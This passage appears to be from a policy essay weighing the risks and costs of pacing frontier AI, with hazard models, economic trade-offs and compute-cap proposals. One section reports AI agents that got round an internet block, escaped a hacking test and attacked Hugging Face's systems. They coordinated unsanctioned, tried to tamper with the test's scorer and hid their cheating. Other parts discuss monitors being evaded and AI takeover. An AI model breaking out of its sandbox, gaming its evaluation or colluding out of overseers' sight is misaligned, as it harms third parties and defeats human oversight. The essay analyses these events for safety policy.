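The Zero Energy result is also a limited guide to real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A member of the public using the released model would face the safeguards, and a company with a good security team might notice an intruder well within 15 hours. But the safeguards don't protect against the developer's internal copies or against someone who steals the model.

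Outside the tests, the change has been slower. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with widely available tools and cheap models, so this rise is poor evidence of what criminals could do with frontier models. It does suggest that ordinary criminals' use of AI lags some months behind what the best models can do in tests.

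People disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Windows on Theory predicts that AI will eventually help defenders more, because it makes fixing bugs cheap and could give even a small charity round-the-clock security staff. But it allows that attackers may adopt AI first. Both could be right, since defenders might win in the end and still suffer a catastrophe during the years when they are behind.

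### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July, without anyone ordering it, OpenAI's models escaped a test, broke into real systems at Hugging Face and stole answers to the test. At first the break-in seemed to involve one or two agents, but an outside investigation found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents, each a separate copy of a model working on its own task, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI never intended them to have.

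Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the investigation and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents began by helping one another cheat on a hacking test. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some ended their own runs early to gather information for the rest.

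The investigators found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people, and there was no sign of a grand plan. But the incident shows that a model without hostile aims can still attack a company unrelated to its instructions if it has a goal and enough skill, and the boundary around it is weak enough. This can happen before the model has any customers. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and law firms would not have prevented the attack.

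The attack came suddenly for Hugging Face, but it had been building inside OpenAI for two months. According to OpenAI, an agent first tried to get round the block on internet access on 8 May, and others succeeded by 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline, and two days later it restarted its hacking tests. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days later, on 19 July. The company now accepts that some of the early signs could have led it to act sooner.

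The damage was small. The agents took some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products. The models were running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. METR and Redwood didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went, so the public relies mainly on OpenAI's account of both.

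Amodei thinks that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation for this, and the whole internet is a much larger target than one company's servers. The Zero Energy results support his argument that the models' skill is growing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a minor part in July, failed that test every time, and its successors solved it within months. The results are weaker evidence about behaviour, because the institute had told the models to attack.

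The July lapse was one of several. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. These were less serious, but they make it hard to blame everything on one company's carelessness.

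### Faster AI research and loss of control

Automated AI R&D could make any of these jumps more sudden. Suppose AI would take a year of ordinary progress to raise an attacker's chance of success at each step from 50 to 90 percent. If AI research went ten times faster, the same change would take about five weeks. Defences would have to improve in the same five weeks, including those that depend on people installing updates or replacing old equipment.

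IFP describes a worrying case in which leaps as large as the one Anthropic's Mythos models made in hacking come every week or even every day. A company might then have no time to learn what one model could do before the next arrived. IFP also considers it possible that full automation would only keep progress at its present rate. Developers might run short of useful data, or the skills models learn on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. The ten-times figure above is therefore an assumption, and the evidence so far can't rule out either case.

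Faster research could also weaken people's control over AI. If models improve more quickly than the methods for monitoring them, they become more likely to find ways around those methods. More speculatively, a company could put a badly behaved model in charge of building its successor, which would then have the same faults and greater abilities. Jones compares the arrival of AI more capable than people to spotting an alien spaceship near Pluto, on its way to Earth. His slides quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks, "How do we retain power over entities more powerful than us, forever?"

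Windows on Theory gives reasons to doubt that people would lose control of AI suddenly. When today's models misbehave, they are usually trying to complete the task they were given, for instance by cheating, and they don't secretly pursue an unrelated aim. If that continues, developers can use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will conspire. A series of increasingly untrustworthy models is then more plausible than a single leap to an AI that takes over, and people should see warning signs along the way.

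The July incident partly fits this account, since the agents were trying to pass their test. It is less reassuring about conspiracies, because hundreds of agents in separate environments cooperated without anyone asking them to and worked on ways to hide their cheating. But they all had similar tasks, so we don't know whether a model told to monitor them would have joined in. There were warning signs, as Windows on Theory would predict, but they didn't prevent the attack.

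### Gradual disempowerment

Catastrophe might also come without a sudden event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future through many small, individually reasonable decisions, even if no AI rebels and no terrorist misuses one.

They argue that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes, since they can strike, refuse to cooperate or shop elsewhere. If AI came to do most of the work, institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted. A company that kept its human managers might lose business to one that didn't, and a government that kept human officials might fall behind a rival state. Losing influence in one area would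 also make it harder to keep in others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even if nearly everyone wanted to.

This possibility undermines the idea that slow growth gives us a safe period before the danger arrives. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, firms spend decades replacing people task by task. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this replacement is itself the danger, and that the economy would look healthy in the statistics while it happened. A hazard rate doesn't describe this danger well either, because it applies to catastrophes that happen in a particular month.

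Slow change could give people time to notice and object. Windows on Theory expects that, as long as democracy survives, voters in economic distress would force governments to respond. But democracy might weaken once governments no longer depended on their citizens' work and taxes. Some oil-rich states can fund themselves without much taxation and face less pressure to answer to the public. Others, such as Norway, had strong democratic institutions before they found oil and have kept them. No country has automated nearly enough work to test this concern directly, so it remains much more speculative than the evidence about hacking.

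Windows on Theory nevertheless guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, it will most likely be through a "hot mess" of many causes rather than a single disaster. In that case, a government that planned to slow AI down after the first great disaster would never have a clear point at which to start.

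## Does delay reduce the danger, and what does it cost?

Even a government that picked the right moment to slow AI down might make a catastrophe more likely. Existing models stay dangerous during a delay, so delaying lowers the total risk only if people use the time to make something safer.

### State hazard and step hazard

*State hazard* is danger that builds up with each month that a model of a given capability exists. In any month, criminals may steal or misuse the model, or it may act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger of each advance to a stronger, untried model, however long the advance takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence*, and Toby Ord later called step hazard "transition risk", as Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

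Suppose a company takes two years instead of one to make the same series of advances. The step hazard stays the same, but the company spends twice as long at each level of capability, so the state hazard doubles. A complete pause removes the step hazard only until work resumes, and the state hazard continues during the pause.

For example, suppose that the cumulative hazard from future AI development is 1.0, that existing models carry a state hazard of 1 percent a month, and that companies could pause for 12 months before going on. Without the pause, the probability of catastrophe is

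1 − e^(−1.0) ≈ 63 percent

If they pause and safety research achieves nothing, the year of waiting adds 0.12 to the cumulative hazard:

1 − e^(−1.12) ≈ 67 percent

If research instead halves all hazard over the year, the later hazard falls to 0.5. The state hazard falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 percent a month during the pause and adds about 0.09:

1 − e^(−0.59) ≈ 44 percent

The same pause could therefore lower the probability by 19 percentage points or raise it by 4.

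Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a general rule. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, w the monthly state hazard while waiting, and m the rate at which research reduces hazard each month. If companies afterwards carry on exactly as they would have done, a pause lowers the total risk when

m·A > w

In the example, a pause is worthwhile only if research reduces hazard by more than 1 percent a month. Research that halves hazard in a year reduces it by almost 6 percent a month, so the pause would still be barely worthwhile if research were a fifth as productive. But if existing models had a state hazard of 6 percent a month, even research that halved hazard in a year wouldn't quite justify waiting. This is a reason to pause early, when existing models are weaker and more of the danger lies ahead.

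### Can a regulator limit both risk and delay?

Nobody knows m, the productivity of safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator could promise without knowing it.

Gan's scenario covers the *takeoff period*, the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. The main numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The danger rises so steeply with capability that three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months.

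The regulator promises that the combined hazard from all frontier companies will never exceed about 4.9 percent a month, and that no capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12-month limit is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up.

Gan first works out the least time in which anyone could meet the ceiling:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, enough for a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. This is 57 times the ceiling.
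2. Cutting the hazard 57-fold means halving it about 5.8 times.
3. If companies put all their compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months.
4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months.

The reduction takes 17.2 months, well within the 30 allowed, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it were half as productive, the reduction would take 34 months and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. Below 57 percent of the assumed productivity (17.2/30), no policy can keep both.

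This calculation is generous, because a company that puts all its compute into safety research never develops the final model. Gan therefore identifies a policy that would work. For the first 12 months, the company does only safety research on its existing model. It then follows its original development path, with every capability arriving exactly a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the company has four times as much. That lets it repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the remaining seven eighths into safety.

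This policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the full assumed productivity, it is 2 percent. Customers get no AI services from the company for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure of the full assumed productivity, a milder version with 7.5 months of learning would reduce customers' loss to 4.1 percent and leave an 8 percent risk of catastrophe.

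Gan assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate whatever the company does with it. That is hard to believe if the company has no customers for two and a half years, since customers and investors pay for the chips. A government would probably have to either pay for the chips or accept slower growth in compute and a more expensive replay.

### How much weight can these numbers bear?

The 8 and 75 percent figures come from forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured any of the important inputs. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent and the 12-month deadline. It also guessed that a system of outside risk assessments would cut the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats that system as if it were a 12-month pause and calculates that each month would have to remove 8.3 percent of later hazard to reach 40 percent. That monthly rate, the central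 number in the calculation, is therefore based on one group's guess about a different policy.

Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. The group Samotsvety Forecasting gave a 25 percent probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Using a lower probability leaves the 57 and 69 percent thresholds unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. If the ceiling were fixed, a less dangerous technology would need less research.

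The result also depends on whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. In Gan's main scenario they apply fully, and a 12-month pause at the start, during which companies move their capability researchers' compute into safety, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half of what people learn becomes obsolete by the end of the takeoff period, and research productivity triples as models improve, the best time to pause is about month 9. Pausing then leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start, so the date matters less than the loss of knowledge.

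Amodei and Soares disagree about whether extra time would help. Amodei could be right about how much researchers can learn from current models even if Soares is right that little of it will carry over to far stronger ones. Gan's equations show how much depends on whether extra time would help, but they contain no evidence about whether it would.

A monthly ceiling on the hazard also still allows a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at 4.9 percent a month for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would reach 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The policy of learning and replaying has a much lower probability of catastrophe because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

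*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, considers more safety research without any delay. If companies take the compute for this research from their customers, mostly early in the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. More safety research may therefore provide much of the benefit that people hope to get from a pause, though in this scenario the remaining risk is still far higher than with a year of learning.

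Growing compute also creates an exception to the rule that a pause without learning only adds danger. When work resumes, the company has more chips than it would have had at the same stage without the pause, so it spends less time at the most dangerous levels. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause without learning lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points if it comes at the start, but raises it if it begins after about month 13. The exception holds only if rapid progress isn't dangerous in itself. If people make more mistakes when models improve quickly, the faster progress after the pause could add more danger than the pause removed.

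### Could faster progress be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress would probably reduce the total risk of an existential catastrophe, or leave it unchanged, if governments responded well. They use "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that kills everyone or does permanent damage on a similar scale. Halting technological progress isn't safe, because people already live with nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer viruses.

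If the hazard depends only on the current level of technology, the cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Suppose a civilisation takes 50 years to get through a dangerous stage with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year. Its cumulative hazard is 0.25, which gives a 22 percent probability of catastrophe. If it gets through in 25 years, the probability is 12 percent. If it takes 500 years, the probability is 92 percent, and if it never leaves the stage, catastrophe is certain.

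Wealth may also reduce the danger. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might then rise before it falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a curve of the same shape that economists have proposed for inequality and pollution. Faster growth would make the safer period come sooner.

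Step hazard weakens this argument. If each discovery carries a fixed risk, speed doesn't directly change the total risk. If the monthly hazard rises with the square of the speed, going twice as fast quadruples the hazard but halves the time spent exposed to it, so the total doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth can then increase transition risk. Progress can be too fast in this case, but the safest speed is still above zero if there is any state hazard.

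They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose safety measures improve with the calendar, whatever happens to technology, so that the hazard in year t is

h(t) = A(t)/(1 + t)²

where A is the level of technology. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and people have a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard adds up without limit and they have no chance.

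Most proposals to buy time assume that AI is like this example. Passing laws, running clinical trials and replacing old equipment take roughly the same number of months whether AI improves quickly or slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high, but they reach this conclusion by assuming a planner who adjusts safety policy as technology advances. Competing AI companies and governments are far from being such a planner.

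The later fall in risk may not happen with AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that people might fail to coordinate, or an AI's values might become fixed before anyone noticed the growing danger. The philosopher David Thorstad raised a related objection to Aschenbrenner's earlier work, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper. He argued that the work links danger to how much people consume, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology, and that people may not behave optimally.

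Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument conflicts less with proposals for pacing than it first appears to. They consider faster technology in general, while pacing would slow only frontier AI and leave vaccines, secure software and safety research free to advance. Their argument is much stronger against stopping all progress, or stopping AI forever, than against taking a year or two to make AI safe.

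### How much risk is faster growth worth?

If delay makes AI safer, people still have to decide how much growth to give up for it. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) considers when society should continue with AI that could greatly raise living standards but might also kill everyone. A preliminary version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), uses the example of an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year people run it. Jones made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

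People should run this AI as long as a year of life is worth less than g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk. Here g/δ is 10. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000, so people should start running the AI and stop when the ratio reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

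With γ = 1, the value of a year of life relative to consumption rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, to raise the ratio from 6 to 10. People would run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today, and it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher. People would stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. With either value of γ, they would never start if the annual risk were 2 percent instead of 1.

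Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI, with all the extinction risk coming at once. The table shows the largest risk that would be worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. In the columns with longer lives, AI halves the death rate, so people live for 200 years on average.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
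|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. As Jones (2025) put it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides for the International Monetary Fund, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone." Longer lives, however, raise the acceptable risk several times over.

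Few economists would defend the top row, because when γ is 1 or less, any chance of infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones found this unappealing in the earlier version. The lower rows are more plausible, and there the case for taking large risks comes almost entirely from medicine.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is far worse, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. If they are right, the acceptable risks are lower. But anyone who counts the loss of future generations also has to count the benefits of longer lives for those generations.

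The table compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but leaves out waiting. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, added a six-month pause that reduces the later annual risk by 5 or 10 percent. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the pause cut risk by 10 percent or people cared a lot about the distant future. It helped least when people were most cautious, probably because cautious people would run the AI only briefly anyway, so making it slightly safer does little for them. Neither Jones's simple calculation nor Houlden's extension covers a technology that people can't switch off once they have what they want from it, which is the case that worries people who fear losing control.

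### Waiting while people die

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the medical case for speed more directly. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean, loosely, AI advanced enough to transform medicine and much else. He compares developing it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing.

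In his simplest calculation, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. The number depends almost entirely on the 1,400. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

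Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. People who die during another year of waiting lose only a chance of a longer life, because the launch might have killed them anyway. With a death rate of 1 in 40 a year and a 50 percent chance of a successful launch, waiting is worth it if research lowers the risk by more than about 1.25 percentage points a year. The table applies these assumptions to an initial risk of 50 percent.

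| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays are justified when research makes steady but unspectacular progress. If progress is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement, and if it is very fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit. Even on assumptions that favour speed, a 50 percent risk of catastrophe usually justifies several years of delay.

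Bostrom probably overstates how many people would die during the first few years of delay. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, more than three times the actual number. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. At today's rate of about 0.8 percent a year, waiting would be worthwhile for a risk reduction about a third as large as the 1 in 40 rate requires.

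In his more detailed calculations, Bostrom often finds it best to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. This strategy assumes that a finished but unused system is fairly safe, which is less plausible after an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If developing the system is itself dangerous, pausing afterward doesn't avoid that danger.

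The larger objection is that Bostrom counts only people now alive. He cites his own 2003 work, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for future generations if they reduce the risk of extinction. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic worried that people would use the calculations as vague support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the paper's point of view was the correct one, but thought it might be part of a better one. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless read the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, and called that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

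The best date for advanced AI differs even among people now alive. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may have no hope of a longer life unless it arrives soon, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait decades. Poorer people also have more to gain from a richer world. A delay that is good for most people can therefore be very bad for others, many of whom are already badly off.

### Do slow gains make delay cheap?

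If the economic gains from AI build up over decades, people lose very little at first by delaying them. In Jones's slower simulation, the gain in income grows from 4 percent in 2040 to 15 percent in 2060. If a one-year pause shifted that whole path back by a year, people would lose about half a percent of their income each year between those dates.

Let G(t) be the percentage gain in year t. A one-year delay costs G(t) − G(t − 1) in that year. When we add up these differences through 2060, every term cancels except G(2060), so the total loss is 15 percent of one year's income. This loss, less than two months' income, is spread over more than thirty years, and most of it falls on people who will be richer than we are. If γ is 2 and incomes double by 2060, each lost dollar will matter only a quarter as much to them as it would to us.

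Delay would cost more if growth were fast. Growth in Jones's "Moore's Law everywhere" simulation eventually reaches 13 percent a year, and at that rate being a year behind would cost about a tenth of that year's income. People who expect explosive growth therefore have a stronger economic reason to object to delay, but they also tend to expect dangerous capabilities sooner.

A pause in frontier AI development might delay the economic gains by less than its full length. If slow adoption is holding the economy back, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, a hospital that hasn't yet installed last year's AI loses little when next year's arrives late. But if automating the remaining weak links requires much more capable AI, as it probably does for nursing and building work, a pause would eventually delay that automation too.

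The same arithmetic applies to medicine, where the losses are harder to dismiss. Bostrom acknowledges that AI systems just short of superintelligence probably wouldn't lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients around the world. Suppose AI eventually halves the death rate, as in Jones's table, but does so steadily over 30 years. At today's number of deaths, a one-year delay would cause about a million extra deaths a year for 30 years, or 31 million in total. The total would be the same if AI halved the death rate immediately, but the extra deaths would all occur in one year.

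Thirty-one million is about 0.4 percent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent would need safety research to remove about 0.8 percent of the danger during the year. Someone who puts it at 5 percent would need research to remove about 8 percent, which is possible but far from certain. If the chance is only 0.3 percent, the delay would not be worth it even if research removed the danger entirely.

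Governments could reduce the number of people who die during a delay by using the AI they already have to speed up medical progress. Bostrom gives the example of treatments, developed without superintelligence, that within five years slow age-related decline by 90 percent. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying over that period than they now face over ten years.

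## How could AI development be slowed, and how much time would each method gain?

To improve AI, companies need chips, researchers and, increasingly, their existing AI models. A government could slow these companies by limiting any of these resources, or by forbidding the companies to train or release a model until they meet some condition. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose numbers Gan used, proposed a set of such rules for the United States about a week after the July statement.

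### A complete pause

The simplest rule in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would forbid any improvement in frontier capabilities, even in models that a company does not release. Companies could use their chips only for *external inference* (running finished models for customers) and would have to leave any other chips idle. An inspector would check that every busy chip was serving a customer.

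Companies could partly get around the pause by generating large amounts of training data beforehand and using it afterwards. During the pause, their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. The rule would also stop any safety research that needs many chips. To exempt that research, inspectors would have to tell it apart from research that makes models stronger, which is hard. The AI Futures Project therefore regards a pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume.

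A company could also pause on its own. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause that might cover only frontier training runs, or small-scale capability research as well. The company would move its staff to safety work and products, and resume training if no other company followed.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A looser rule would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models stronger. Compute is practical to limit because frontier AI needs so much of it and the chips come from a very specific supply chain, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out.

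Much safety research also makes models more capable, and a company knows far better than an inspector which of its projects do. The requirement to publish is meant to discourage companies from hiding capability research in the safety share, since a company that did so would fund the work itself and give the results to its competitors. But companies might then keep their best secret methods out of safety research, which would make that research less relevant to their strongest models. The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5 percent, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules were working.

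Companies could cheat on the customer share too. An outside firm could buy access to a model, use it to generate training data and sell the data to the developer. The developer could also train on its records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes banning both and having auditors work inside the companies to check.

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) simplified this into a single cap on the share of compute spent on capability research. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly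 improves itself, by about a year. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

The cap depends on which work counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds AI up. The definition that is hardest to cheat would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave no room for safety research.

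A company might also run experiments on outside chips that don't appear in its records. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 15 percent could really be using 21 percent.

### How much does less compute slow progress?

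*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that cutting research compute by 90 percent would slow AI progress about sixfold, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. This is a median estimate from a model in which capability depends on the chips used for training and on software, meaning the algorithms that get more out of each chip. In the model, progress slows tenfold at first and then partly recovers, because better software makes up for some of the missing chips.

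How far the pace of progress recovers depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With fewer chips, a company needs better software to reach the same capability, so it has to find more of the harder ideas. If ideas got harder to find extremely quickly, the slowdown would stay near tenfold. If they barely got harder to find, progress would slow only as much as research does.

Gan assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of compute, so a tenfold cut in compute slows research by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Larsen and Dean's example reduces capability research from 64 to 15 percent of compute, a 4.3-fold cut. Research would then go about half as fast on Gan's assumption, or about a third as fast if the sixfold estimate scales in the same way.

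A cap on the *share* of compute used for capability research also gets weaker as companies buy chips. Suppose a company's chips double every six months and a rule cuts the share it uses for capability research from 64 to 20 percent. After ten months, it would have as many chips on capability research as before the rule. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant share also gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when time is less valuable.

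Governments could slow the growth of compute instead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. A doubling time of seven months would become 14. But this result assumes that AI can't speed up its own software research without more chips, and people fear that automated AI R&D would do that.

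### Who should give up the compute?

In the plan that lowered Gan's probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, the compute for extra safety research came from customers. Gan also considers whether to take it from capability research instead. That would delay stronger models, while taking it from customers would not. The delay would give safety researchers more time but also prolong the state hazard.

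Taking compute from either customers or capability research hurts customers. Research uses much of the compute during the takeoff period, and completing the period could free those chips for customers. Taking compute from capability research would delay completion and postpone this gain. In Gan's main scenario, it is better to take the compute from capability research if completion would improve customers' services by less than 34 percent. If all the freed chips could serve customers at once, the improvement would be larger than that, and it would be better to take the compute from customers now.

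That answer reverses if capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute. When Gan's research share is 50 percent, giving up five percentage points slows research by about 5 percent, but when the share is 73 percent, it slows research by only 3.5 percent. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that may be safety work, but the figure suggests that companies could do much more safety research by slowing their capability research a little, without taking compute from customers now.

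### A waiting period before a model builds its successors

Another rule would let companies train a stronger model but make them wait before using it for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggested a *waiting period* of perhaps nine months. Amodei now proposes an initial 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During the wait, the company could test and sell the model, so the public would see it before it began to speed up the company's research. The wait would also delay any chance for the model to sabotage research or pass its faults to its successor.

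The rule slows AI most if automated research turns out to be very fast. This gives it an unusual political advantage, because people who doubt that automated research will be very fast should expect the rule to burden them little.

Inspectors would have to see what each model was doing inside the company and decide whether it was AI research. An exception for safety research would tempt companies to relabel other work as safety. Companies could also run the new model on unrecorded chips. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule about models needs verified records of compute.

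*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time different waiting periods would gain. The figures are medians from a wide range of simulated outcomes.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

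The delays grow because the company repeatedly has to work without its newest model. Each model adds less than a full waiting period, since researchers can keep using older ones. But as progress speeds up, a three-month-old model becomes a much weaker substitute for the latest.

These estimates rest on assumptions that favor the longer waiting period. Lifland assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none significant by itself. The 14-day figures assume that a company keeps the rule throughout the takeoff period, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

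### Why a six-week training delay gains only days

Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because staff can still run experiments, improve algorithms and train existing models further, and they can use the chips that pretraining would have occupied.

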